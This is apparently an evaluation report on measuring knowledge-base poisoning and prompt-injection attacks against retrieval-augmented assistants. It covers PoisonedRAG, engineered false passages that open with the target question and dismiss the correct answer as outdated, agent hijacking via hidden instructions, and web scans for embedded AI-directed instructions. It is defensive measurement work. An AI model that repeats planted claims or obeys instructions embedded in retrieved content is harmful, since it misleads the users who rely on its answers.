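PoisonedRAG is still the attack that most later studies use for comparison. For M target questions, Zou and colleagues define its success rate as:

ASR = (1/M) × Σ I[LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ]

As before, D is the original knowledge base and E stands for the retrieved passages. G is the set of planted texts, Rᵢ is the answer the attacker wants for question Qᵢ, and I is 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't.

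Zou and colleagues picked 100 closed-ended questions from each of three datasets, in ten batches of ten. They planted five texts for each question and had the retriever return five passages. On Natural Questions, whose knowledge base held about 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia, PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer on 97% of the target questions.

The attack planted as many texts as the model received, so the planted texts could fill its whole context. On average, 4.8 of the five retrieved passages (96%) were planted. The test therefore shows that an attacker who knows a question in advance can take over its search results, and that the model then repeats the claim made in almost every passage it receives. It is much weaker evidence of how the model would respond to one false passage and four true ones.

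Without any attack, the same system failed to answer 30% of these questions correctly. At least 27 of the attack's 97 successes were therefore on questions the system missed anyway, so the attack spoiled at most 70 correct answers. The models are also old. The main tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Vicuna and PaLM 2, which Google has since retired.

The 97% also covers only questions the attacker chose. Zou and colleagues tested 1,000 other questions. In the black-box version, planted texts reached the model for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. In the white-box version, planted texts reached the model for 0.9% and changed 0.4% of the answers. Someone asking this system an ordinary question during the attack would almost certainly have noticed nothing.

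### Thirteen attacks and some newer models

Zhang and colleagues compared 13 attacks and seven defences under the same conditions, with GPT-4o-mini generating the answers. Seven of the attacks are designed to produce a false answer chosen by the attacker. The other six are designed to make the system refuse to answer, so their success rates measure a different kind of harm.

The black-box version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of the Natural Questions targets, well below the original 97%. Planted texts again made up 96% of the retrieved passages, so the retriever did not cause the drop. Zhang and colleagues suspected the model that wrote the planted texts, which in their main test was also GPT-4o-mini. When they used the stronger GPT-4.1 to write them, success rose to 84%. They kept GPT-4o-mini for the full benchmark partly because of its price, estimating that one attack on one dataset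 would cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini and $96 with GPT-4.1, a difference that a determined attacker might well pay.

Adding genuine documents had a bigger effect. With five extra texts supporting the correct answer to each question, the attack's success rate fell from 62% to 11%, and with 30 it fell to 3%. The test favoured this defence, however, because a model wrote the extra texts for those very questions and each text began with the question, which pushed it up the rankings. A retailer could write such texts for its 50 most common questions, but could hardly do so for everything a customer might ask.

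TrustRAG did best of the seven defences, cutting the same attack's success rate from 62% to 5%. But the defended system answered 68% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% for the undefended system when it wasn't under attack. Zhang and colleagues found TrustRAG often discarded every retrieved passage, even when all were genuine. Reports should therefore always give a defended system's accuracy alongside its ASR.

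Results from 2026 cover newer models but don't reduce to a single figure like the 97%. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tried 15 attack scenarios on each of five models. The attack succeeded in seven scenarios (47%) against GPT-5.3, nine (60%) against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 (93%) against Llama 4. It works only if two planted documents reach the model together. In a separate retrieval test, they did so 38% of the time when the system searched by embeddings alone, and never when it also matched keywords. The complete attack would therefore probably succeed less often than the rates for the models suggest.

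Jiao and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG's original planted texts against GPT-5 with the GuardRAG defence switched on, and recorded success rates of 0% on two datasets and 6% on the third. On the two datasets with 0%, the defence had removed all the planted passages before GPT-5 could read them. The low rates are therefore not evidence that newer models have solved the problem.

### Why a stronger attacker would do better

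Published tests use known attacks, which often suit a different system. Phantom, one of Zhang and colleagues' 13 attacks, never succeeded in their main test on Natural Questions. When they changed the formula that the retriever uses to score similarity, it succeeded 97% of the time. A company that tested Phantom only on the first set-up would have reported an ASR of 0%. Its retriever might be harder to attack, but the company couldn't tell from this test whether a version of Phantom built for that retriever would have worked.

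*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) describes a similar problem with commercial systems, which usually split documents into chunks and rerank them. Existing attacks became much weaker under these conditions, and an attack designed for them did consistently better. Defences can also look good when the attacks used to test them weren't designed to beat them, and Xu and colleagues found that few studies test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

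The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how much more often an attack succeeds when it is tailored to a model. It tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website so that an AI agent reading it carries out a harmful task. The goal differs from planting a false answer, but both attacks work through content that the system reads. According to CAISI's *Technical Blog* of January 2025, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time.

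They developed the attacks on one random set of tasks and measured them on another, so the attacks were not simply tuned to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments. The retailer's team should split its questions in the same way, because revising a document until it works on one question shows little about whether it would work on another.

The same model could thus have had a reported ASR of 11% or 81%, and 81% is only what one group of testers achieved. Testers who put in more effort tend to find more weaknesses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others. Attacks that beat the more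 robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was rarer. A tester with little time may therefore learn more by starting with attacks that have beaten a strong model.

### Repeated attempts

Most tests give the attacker one attempt per question. With k independent attempts, his chance of at least one success is again 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises quickly even when p, the chance per attempt, is small:

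| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 72% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |

Even if an attack succeeds only 5% of the time, an attacker who can try it 25 times would probably succeed at least once. The retailer should report the success rate for a single attempt and, if its threat model allows more attempts, the measured rate of at least one success within that number.

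A report should measure how often an attack succeeds at least once over repeated attempts, rather than calculate this from the single-attempt rate, because attempts are seldom independent. CAISI attempted each attack 25 times on five hijacking tasks with an average single-attempt success rate of 57%. Treating the attempts as independent gives a rate indistinguishable from 100%, but the measured average was 80%.

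This is partly because 57% was an average over very different tasks. If attacks succeed 71% of the time on four tasks and never on a fifth, the average is 57%. After 25 attempts at each task, an attack has almost certainly succeeded on each of the first four but still hasn't on the fifth, so the average is 80%. CAISI's individual rates may have been different, but the average behaves this way whenever some targets are much harder than others. Evaluators therefore have to apply the formula to each target separately and then average the results.

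The same could happen in the retailer's test. If the retriever never returns the planted document for the 20 questions on which the attack failed, asking them again changes nothing, and the ASR stays at 80% even after a thousand attempts, whereas the formula predicts 96% after two. Repeating a question also makes little difference if the model is set to always give its most likely answer, because its replies will be much the same.

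Dependence can also help the attacker. If he reads the assistant's reply and uses it to revise his document, his tenth attempt is likely to be better than his first, and the formula will underestimate his chance of success. If he leaves the earlier documents in place, they may support one another, as the planted passages did in PoisonedRAG. The company can make success less likely by blocking his account after the third suspicious review.

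Repeated attempts can also come from customers. Suppose a planted review makes the system give the false returns period 20% of the time, at random, and ten customers ask about laptops. On average, two of them will get the false answer, and the chance that at least one will is 89%.

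## Testing the same questions with clean, mistaken and attacked documents

A planted document is false, and the attacker has also tried to make it rank highly and sound convincing. The retailer's 5% typical error rate and 80% attack success rate (ASR) don't show how much of the attack's success depends on that effort. Perhaps an ordinary outdated page about returns would have misled the assistant nearly as often. To find out, the team can run the same questions under three conditions: with the knowledge base untouched, with a plausible mistake added for each question, and with an engineered document added instead that gives the same wrong answer.

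For the laptop question, the mistake might be a page in the site's usual style that gives the returns period as 90 days. The engineered version might open with the customer's exact question, followed by a warning that the 14-day period still listed on older pages is wrong. The model, the prompt, the number of passages and the questions stay the same throughout. If the team tested mistakes on warranty questions and attacks on laptop questions, it couldn't tell whether a difference came from the documents or from the subject.

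### One false passage, written two ways

Korn ran a test of this kind in May 2026 on 921 questions from Natural Questions, with about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages as the knowledge base and GPT-5-mini writing the answers. For each question, GPT-5.2 made up a plausible wrong answer and wrote a passage of 80 to 120 words stating it in the style of a reference work. GPT-5.2 then wrote an engineered passage for the same wrong answer, using a published attack called CorruptRAG-AK. The engineered passage starts with the target question, which makes the retriever rank it highly. It then calls the correct answer an error from outdated sources and states that the latest data confirm the wrong one.

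Korn added only one passage per question. The basic design retrieves ten passages once and writes one answer from them, so the model received at most one false passage among the ten. In PoisonedRAG, planted texts could make up all the retrieved passages.

The basic design got 8.0% of the questions wrong with clean documents. It gave the false answer on 32.8% of the questions when the knowledge base contained the plain passage, which looks like an ordinary mistake, and on 83.0% when it contained the engineered passage.

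Because the questions were the same, Korn could also compare the results question by question. Both passages fooled the system on 292 questions, and neither did on 147. Only the engineered passage fooled it on 472, and only the plain one on ten. Separate success rates for the two passages would not have shown this overlap, because the same rates could occur if each passage fooled the system on many questions where the other failed.

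The engineered passage had two advantages. It reached the model on almost every question, while the plain passage did so on about 61.5%, and it was more persuasive once it got there. Korn separates the two by looking at the questions on which both passages reached the model:

wording effect = ASR of engineered passage − ASR of plain passage, on those questions only

retrieval effect = total gap − wording effect

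By this calculation, the passage's wording accounts for 32.2 points of the 50.2-point advantage, or about two-thirds, and retrieval accounts for the remaining 18.0.

However, the split depends on which advantage one adds first. If the engineered passage had reached the model only on the questions where the plain one did, by Korn's figures it would still have succeeded on about 52% of all questions. Better wording would then account for about 20 points of the gap and better retrieval for about 30. The two advantages multiply, so neither has a fixed share. A retailer deciding whether to spend money on the retriever or the model should calculate how each change would affect its own ASR.

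### Four denominators

Korn reports every success rate over four sets of questions. The first set is all the questions. The second contains only those for which the false passage reached the model. The third contains only those the system answered correctly with clean documents, which gives the clean-conditioned rate. The fourth applies both restrictions. For the basic design, the results were:

| Questions counted | Plain passage | Engineered passage |
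|---|---|---|
| All questions | 32.8% | 83.0% |
| False passage reached the model | 52.1% | 83.0% |
| Correct with clean documents | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Both | 49.3% | 81.9% |

The first two rates for the plain passage describe the same replies. The passage reached the model on 61.5% of the questions and succeeded on 52.1% of those, which gives 32.0% of all questions (0.615 × 0.521). The other 0.8 points of the overall rate come from about seven questions on which the system gave the false answer without receiving the passage. These were ordinary errors that happened to match the answer GPT-5.2 had made up.

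Excluding the questions the system already got wrong lowers the rate slightly, because they were the easiest to attack. Korn's percentages imply that the plain passage succeeded on about 42 of those 74 questions and the engineered one on about 70.

The attack success rate over all questions measures what an attacker would achieve on that list. Counting only questions where the retriever returned the false passage is more useful to an engineer studying how well the model handles such passages. Counting only questions the system answered correctly with clean documents measures the share of correct answers that the attack spoiled. The rate with both restrictions is best for comparing systems that differ in retrieval and ordinary accuracy, but it is the furthest from what a user would experience.

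Comparing rates from different rows can be misleading. For example, comparing 49.3% for the plain passage with 83.0% for the engineered one would make the gap appear to be 34 points instead of 50.

### Four system designs

Korn put the same questions and passages to three other designs, all using GPT-5-mini. The agentic design can reword its query and search again. In the debate design, ten copies of the model each read one passage and argue over several rounds, and another copy sums up. The recursive design receives whole Wikipedia articles, typically about 2,600 passages, and writes code to search and compare them, calling itself on selected parts.

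| Design | Correct with clean documents | ASR, plain passage | ASR, engineered passage | Wrong answer given, engineered passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 92.0% | 32.8% | 83.0% | 73% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 11.4% | 45.9% | 29% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 18.7% | 27.0% | 29% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 34.2% | 51.9% | 2% |

The basic, agentic and recursive designs were almost equally accurate with clean documents, but the engineered passage succeeded three times as often against the basic design as against the recursive one. A team that tested only with clean documents would have had no reason except speed to choose one design over another.

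The recursive design may have done well because it compares passages more carefully, or because one false passage has little influence among 2,600. Korn could not separate the two explanations. The larger context also makes the recursive design look worse against the plain passage, because the passage reached it on about 94.5% of the questions, compared with 61.5% for the agentic design. Over all questions, the plain passage succeeded on 18.7% against the recursive design and 11.4% against the agentic one. With both restrictions applied, the rates were 16.1% and 14.9%, which are too close to show which design resisted the passage better.

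The last column gives the share of all 921 replies that Korn's judge, also GPT-5-mini, classed as incorrect. The debate design had only 14 such replies, although by Korn's count the attack succeeded 478 times. Korn counts a success when a reply contains the false answer and does not produce the correct one, which evidently includes replies that offer both answers without choosing. The debate design often did that. Even with clean documents, it failed to commit to an answer on 41.4% of the questions, perhaps partly because Korn's version departs from the original.

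Hedged replies matter for the other designs too. If only wrong answers count as failures, the recursive design loses its lead over the agentic one, and both fail 29% of the time. A retailer that can tolerate hedged replies might choose the agentic design because it took a median of 11 seconds to answer, compared with nearly 80 for the recursive one.

### Why the 8% is not a typical error rate

The basic design's 8% result doesn't measure ordinary use, because Korn kept only questions for which the retriever had found a known correct document among its top ten passages. The three results therefore don't form a scale from ordinary use through bad data (33%) to attack (83%).

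That left about 1,070 of the 3,452 questions in the test set. Korn then dropped 229 whose made-up wrong answer might also have been right. These numbers do not quite add up, since 1,070 minus 229 is 841, not the stated 921. The first filter is sensible for a paired test, because adding a false passage shows little about how the system handles a conflict if it had no correct passage to begin with. But missing the right passage is one of the main ways a RAG system fails in ordinary use, and the filter excluded most such cases from the error counts.

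The effect could be large. If the system got half of the excluded questions wrong, its error rate over all 3,452 would be about 0.31 × 8% + 0.69 × 50% = 37%. The true share is unknown, and GPT-5-mini probably remembers many of the answers from training. Still, an error rate of 8% on the questions that passed the filter is compatible with a much higher rate on the full set or on the questions that a particular company's customers ask.

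### A clean condition that wasn't clean

A clean condition can't serve as a baseline if it contains tampered documents, which can happen by accident. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) corrects an earlier study by Fasolino in which the published baseline had one corrupted passage in every run where the software could find something to change.

In both versions, a small Llama model received three passages per question and had to answer only from them. Fasolino's software altered the passages after retrieval, by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a "not". To decide how many to alter, the original software took a requested share p and calculated

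m = max(1, ⌊3p⌋)

where ⌊3p⌋ is 3p rounded down. When p is zero, the formula still gives one. The supposed no-attack condition was therefore an attack with one passage.

Fasolino had also run each question with genuinely clean passages and got 115 correct answers out of 147, against 102 in the supposed baseline. Only the clean run was correct on 14 questions, and only the baseline was correct on one. He had attributed the difference to randomness in the model and strict scoring, but random variation should have favored each run about equally often. A reviewer asked him to look for an error. Some of the baseline replies placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, which no clean passage did.

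For the rerun, Fasolino had the software check that the two prompts were identical whenever it was supposed to change nothing. The model's two replies then matched word for word in 88% of the pairs, with 115 correct in one set and 114 in the other. The retailer can also run its clean condition twice to see how many answers change by chance. Korn ran each condition only once, so his clean-conditioned rates may include a few answers that would have gone wrong even without the false passage.

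Fasolino found a second fault, in the number of passages that the software actually altered. Asked to change a number in all three passages, it managed this in only 6% of cases, because most passages had no suitable number. He therefore grouped the new runs by the alterations made instead of those requested:

| Passages altered | Runs | Correct answer lost | False claim repeated | Declined to answer |
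|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The "correct answer lost" column covers only runs in which the model was right with clean passages. It counts any reply that is no longer correct, including a refusal, so its 72.0% is not an ASR. With all three passages altered, the model repeated the false claim in only 15.2% of runs and declined to answer in most runs. Even 15.2% may be too high for an ASR, because 58% of the replies that repeated a false claim across the whole experiment also declined to commit to it.

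The rows also contain different questions, which could account for some of the rise from 35.7% to 72.0%. In the zero row, the software had tried to alter a passage and found nothing to change. The model declined 31.3% of the time in those runs, compared with 12.2% in ordinary clean runs, probably because the retrieved passages held little information on those questions. The 0.4% is still a good check on the method because each run is compared with its own clean answer.

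Fasolino added two more conditions that take little effort to run. With no documents and permission to answer from memory, the model was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% with clean documents. With three true but irrelevant passages, it declined every question, although it could answer most of them from memory. Retrieval made the system worse on these questions, which were about famous people and places. It would surely help with questions about a retailer's policies, which no model has memorised. The study used only 37 distinct questions and one small model, so its methods are more useful to others than its percentages.

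### Which mistakes do the most harm

Korn's plain passage always states a wrong answer, but a knowledge base can have other flaws. The RAGStress benchmark compares four kinds of damage. Yang and colleagues turned about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions into short reference articles that state the correct option. Claude 3 Haiku then wrote 12 damaged versions of each article, covering each kind of damage at three levels of severity. Some versions replace the correct answer with a wrong one. Others keep it but add a statement that contradicts it, a mistyped number or off-topic sentences.

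The team asked five models 700 of the questions under 15 conditions. For each condition, a search filter limited the retriever to the relevant kind of article, so every condition used the same index and retriever. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three levels of severity.

| Articles retrieved | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
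|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Correct answer replaced | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction added | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Number mistyped | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Off-topic text added | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| All versions mixed | 95.0 | 82.4 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

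With clean articles, the models scored almost the same, as expected, because those articles name the right option. When the articles gave a wrong answer, all five models did worse than with no articles, and their scores differed widely. Qwen3-32B was right more often than Claude Opus 4.6 without documents, but less than half as often with false ones. A model's own knowledge is therefore a poor guide to whether a bad document will mislead it.

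The small effect of mistyped numbers probably doesn't carry over to the retailer's assistant. In the test, the typo left the letter of the correct option in place, so a model could still choose it. The retailer's assistant has no options to choose from, so if a scanning error turned 14 days into 41, it would probably tell the customer 41 days.

The severity of the damage mattered less than its kind, and the most obvious damage did not always lower scores the most. Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 56% with both the subtlest and the most obvious contradictions, but 41% with those in between. This could be a quirk of Claude 3 Haiku's writing, since it set the severity levels and no human checked them.

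In the mixed condition, where the retriever could return any version, about 79% of the passages it returned were damaged, but the models still answered 75% to 95% of the questions correctly. This doesn't show that a system can cope with a knowledge base that is mostly wrong, because most of the damaged passages would still have helped the model. Half of the 12 damaged versions keep the correct answer and don't dispute it, and only three remove it.

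In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how nine models respond when information is missing. They generated 48,322 questions from several hundred company filings, economic surveys and US housing reports, and used 6,000 of them in the test. They reworded the questions or added typing errors, and they either translated the correct passage into another language and back or cut the answer out of it. In another condition, they gave the models the results from three different retrievers.

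The robustness measure depends on what the model can answer without documents. A model that already knows the answer must still give it, whatever passage it receives. A model that doesn't know must answer correctly if the passage contains the answer and otherwise say that the information is missing. Scores for changes to documents ranged from 0.36 for GPT-4.1-nano to 0.51 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. All nine models scored higher on changes to the question, between 0.55 and 0.65.

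A robustness score of 0.4 does not mean that users would get wrong answers 60% of the time, because the test counts some refusals as failures. Zeng and colleagues prompt the model to answer strictly from the passages and to reply "no such info" if they are unrelated to the question. When the passage lacks the answer, a model that follows this instruction fails the test if it could have answered from memory. This probably explains part of the low scores. The retailer would want its assistant to refuse in these cases, because a returns period remembered from training could be years out of date.

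### From written mistakes to real ones

Korn suggests that the plain passage can stand in for accidental corruption. Its style is probably suitable, since GPT-5.2 wrote it to be fluent and plausible, with no tricks to improve its ranking. But GPT-5.2 knew the questions and wrote a passage to answer each of the 921, while the retailer's mistakes cover only some of its subjects. The 32.8% is therefore an estimate of how often a false passage misleads the system when one exists for the question, not of how often users get wrong answers because of bad documents.

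Real mistakes can also be more harmful than Korn's. Because of his filter, the passages normally included a correct document alongside the false one. But the retailer's old returns policy may be the only page on returns, or the knowledge base may hold five copies of it.

The evidence is mixed on whether models treat invented passages like real ones. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites and searched Google and Bing for evidence on each. Half of the passages took no clear position on the claim or didn't say enough to settle it, while passages in the two artificial comparison datasets always took a side. Two small models relied on supporting evidence less when it was real than when it was artificial. This suggests that a tidy invented passage may mislead a model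 more often than the messy text in most knowledge bases, though checking claims is a different task from answering customers' questions.

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, found the opposite bias, with crude substitutions making models look more likely to keep their own answers than they are. Earlier researchers had swapped names in passages, producing, for instance, a text in which the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven. Models often kept their own answers despite such passages, up to 75% of the time on one dataset. Kortukov and colleagues instead took questions that models got wrong and gave them real passages with the right answer. The three models in their main results kept their old answer in no more than 6.2% of cases on any dataset. Because these passages were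 true, the test doesn't directly show how models respond to real mistakes.

Outdated documents are better evidence, because they are real text that was once correct. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and generated 96,124 questions about them. Their search engine held both old and new versions of the articles. They tested three models on 10,000 of the questions, giving one point for a correct answer, zero for expressing uncertainty and minus one for a wrong or misleading answer. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, scored 51.7%. This score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong or misleading ones, so it can be lower than the model's accuracy. For example, a model that got 70% right and 18% wrong and declined the rest would score 52%.

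Performance fell by at least 20% when the model received an outdated passage along with the current one, even though the prompt gave the current date and the date each document was last changed, and told the model to prefer the latest information. Adding dates to the retailer's policies may therefore not be enough.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, studied why dates help so little. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had reversed, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule its *Chevron* doctrine. They asked each model the question without documents and, if it answered correctly, asked again with a short statement of the old guidance and its year. Without an instruction to trust the document, 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's became wrong. These figures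 rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. Many RAG prompts contain a similar instruction because models need it to use new information. In the matching test with current documents, models followed them 97% to 100% of the time.

These rates are calculated over the questions a model gets right without documents, whereas Korn's clean-conditioned set is based on questions for which the model had clean documents to read. The model also received only the outdated statement, without the current one. The rates are therefore closer to what happens when the retailer has forgotten to publish its new policy than when both versions are online.

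In another test on 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the date the prompt gave as today's. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. This supports marking an old policy "replaced on 1 March" if the retailer has to keep it in the knowledge base.

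None of these studies measured how much accidental corruption adds to a typical error rate. That would take questions sampled from a system's users and the documents the system searches. The retailer has both, so it can run a paired test. It removes every document it knows to be outdated or wrong from a copy of the knowledge base, then runs the 1,000 questions sampled from its logs again. If the number of wrong answers falls from 50 to 35, the removed documents account for 1.5 points of the 5% typical error rate. The full contribution could be larger, because mistakes that nobody has noticed will still be in the knowledge base.

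## Estimating how often users meet an attack

The retailer knows that its assistant gets 5% of ordinary questions wrong, and that a document planted for a question misleads it about 80% of the time. To work out how many customers an attacker would mislead, the retailer also needs the exposure rate, which is the share of real queries for which a planted document reaches the model. A one-line formula links the three rates, but the exposure rate is much harder to estimate because most of the published evidence counts suspicious web pages rather than the users whose questions lead to them.

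### Combining the rates

For any query, either a planted document reaches the model or none does. Let x be the exposure rate, a the error rate on exposed queries and t the error rate on all the others. Exposed queries with wrong answers make up a share xa of the total, and unexposed ones a share (1 − x)t, so:

overall error rate = (1 − x)t + xa

If t is the error rate on ordinary queries, a is the error rate on attacked queries and x is the share of queries attacked, the overall error rate is (1 − x)t + xa. This equals t + x(a − t), so attacks add x(a − t) to the error rate. With t at 5%, a at 80% and x at 1 in 100,000, they add 0.00075 percentage points. At those rates, a retailer that handles 100,000 questions a month would have one customer exposed to an attack and about 5,000 ordinary wrong answers. Attacked queries produce as many wrong answers as all the others when xa = (1 − x)t, or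 x = t/(t + a) = 5/85, which is about 5.9%.

The attack success rate (ASR) can be used as the value of *a* only if it is calculated over the questions for which a planted document reached the model. An ASR over all target questions already includes the chance of that happening, so multiplying it by *x* counts the chance twice. The value of *a* should also include wrong or useless replies that don't give the attacker's answer. The 80% used here assumes that a planted document reached the model on all 100 of the retailer's target questions and that the other 20 answers were right.

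### Live traffic already contains attacks

A random sample of live traffic includes exposed queries at their natural rate. If x were 1%, the retailer's sample would have an error rate of about 5.75%, including the 0.75 points added by attacks. An analyst who used 5.75% as t in the formula would count the attacks twice and report 6.5%.

To get t, the team has to check which documents reached the model for each sampled query and leave out the queries where it recognises a planted one. None of the retailer's 1,000 sampled questions retrieved a planted document, so its 5% can serve as t. But this doesn't show that x is negligible, because if one query in 1,000 retrieved a planted document, a sample of 1,000 would still contain no such queries 37% of the time.

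### Two scans of the public web

The largest counts of attacks outside the laboratory are of prompt injections, which are instructions embedded in a web page for any AI system that reads it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, revised in November) searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known injection phrasings and checked the matches by hand. It found 12,075 embedded instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

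Few of these instructions are meant to change an answer in someone's favour. The team added cases from two other search services, for a total of 15,387, and sorted them all by purpose. More than half are meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by telling it to produce gibberish. Thousands of others tell scrapers not to reuse personal data or copyrighted text, or are meant to reveal whether a visitor is a bot. Only 1,521, about a tenth, promote a product, demand a good review or otherwise manipulate a reputation. If the mix is similar in Common Crawl, instructions of this last kind appear on roughly one page in a million.

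The instructions also seldom worked. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of them to 13 models in four page formats, for 5,200 trials, and asked for a summary of each page. The models followed the embedded instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The highest rate for any group was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Plain text is probably the closest format to what a typical RAG system uses, and its rate across all 13 models was 3.9%. Some of the lower rates for other formats are misleading because long pages exceeded the models' input limits and the models produced no usable summary.

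In April 2026 Google published a scan of the same archive. It searched for phrases such as "if you are an AI", used its Gemini model to classify each match by intent, and had people review the results. Most of the raw matches were harmless articles explaining prompt injection. The rest included pranks, notes to help AI summarisers, attempts to keep AI agents away and promotion by businesses. A small number contained instructions to steal data or delete files, but Google saw little sophistication in them and thought most were individuals' experiments or pranks.

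Google also ran the scan on several monthly versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. The post gives no totals, so the rise could be from a very small base. At that pace, the number would roughly triple in a year. A rate of one page in 100,000 would then become three in 100,000. If x were that low, the increase would hardly change the retailer's overall error rate.

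### What a search for phrases misses

Both scans rely on wording that the researchers already knew. Khodayari and colleagues list what their method can miss: disguised instructions, languages other than English, text inside images, and sites that show the instruction only to AI agents. They call their count a lower bound. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, which AI search engines use. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of these engines' citations, found that social media accounted for about 9% of citations to the 25 most cited sites.

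Neither scan counts planted false facts, which is the bigger gap for someone testing a RAG system. A review that falsely gives the returns period as 90 days contains no instruction to an AI and no suspicious phrase. Much of the planted text in the experiments on false answers also lacks both. The scans therefore provide almost no evidence of how common this attack is.

*GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a phrase search can overlook. The team studied a Chinese network that publishes promotional articles so that AI assistants will recommend its clients, a service the trade calls generative engine optimization. They paid for two articles about a fictitious company, noted which accounts published them, and searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients. They traced 466,357 apparent placements to 1,985 accounts on three platforms. The articles read like ordinary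 buyers' guides, and fewer than 1% of the 2026 titles mention an AI assistant. A promotional article need not be false, so the total is not a count of planted documents as this report defines them. But the total for this one network is about 30 times the number of prompt injections that Khodayari and colleagues found.

### From web pages to users' questions

If an AI search engine gave its model ten pages picked at random from the web, about one query in 12,000 would include a page with an embedded instruction, based on the rate Khodayari and colleagues found. Search engines don't pick pages at random, however, and how they choose pages can make the exposure rate much higher or lower.

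Ranking keeps out most attacks that aren't tuned for retrieval. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that untuned malicious text never reached the top results for natural queries in 11 collections, while tuned text nearly always did. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, built pages to rank highly for 300 scientific queries, and the pages reached the top ten 94% of the time with a keyword-based retriever. A filter cut this to 16%, though the attackers in the test did not try to evade it.

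Exposure to an attack doesn't always lead to harm. In a follow-up on 104 cases in which the crafted page had reached the top five, Zhou and colleagues could not confirm that either of two small models carried out the embedded instruction, even without the filter. Attacks succeed more often on other systems. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested Co-STORM, which searches the web repeatedly before writing up what it finds. When the attack altered one frequently retrieved page, Co-STORM retrieved that page for 60.6% of the queries, and the planted content appeared in the output for 30.7%. The content never appeared when the page wasn't retrieved, so it reached the output in about half the cases where the page was retrieved. The 60.6% is an exposure rate only for queries that the attack targeted, so it can't serve as x for a whole population of users.

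Khodayari and colleagues also found lower rates of embedded instructions on the 10,000 most visited domains and much higher rates beyond the top 100,000. A search engine that favours well-known sites should therefore expose its users to these instructions less often than the share of pages containing them suggests. AI search weakens that protection a little. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries through six AI search engines, and five cited less popular sites on average than Google's ordinary search.

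The same team also checked the cited domains against security companies' blacklists. The lists flagged between 0.23% and 0.42% of the domains, depending on the engine, with ordinary Google and Bing at the two ends of the range. These rates are hundreds of times the share of pages with embedded instructions, but they measure something else, because a blacklisted site may spread malware without containing false information, and the lists would not catch a site that gives a false returns period.

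The number of malicious pages on the web does not reliably predict x for a private knowledge base. If the retailer's assistant searches only policies that its lawyers approved, x is zero unless an insider or an intruder adds a malicious document. If it also searches customer reviews, one malicious review can raise x more than 10,000 malicious web pages that the assistant never reads.

Attackers can also choose which questions to target, such as those on profitable subjects or those with few reliable sources. Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants questions that the network's articles targeted, such as which brand to buy in a given category. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the team could retrieve, or 20% if genuine coverage of the clients is also counted. Even the lower figure is thousands of times the share of pages with embedded instructions. It varied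 widely between assistants, at 18% for Baidu's Wenxin and 0% for ChatGPT.

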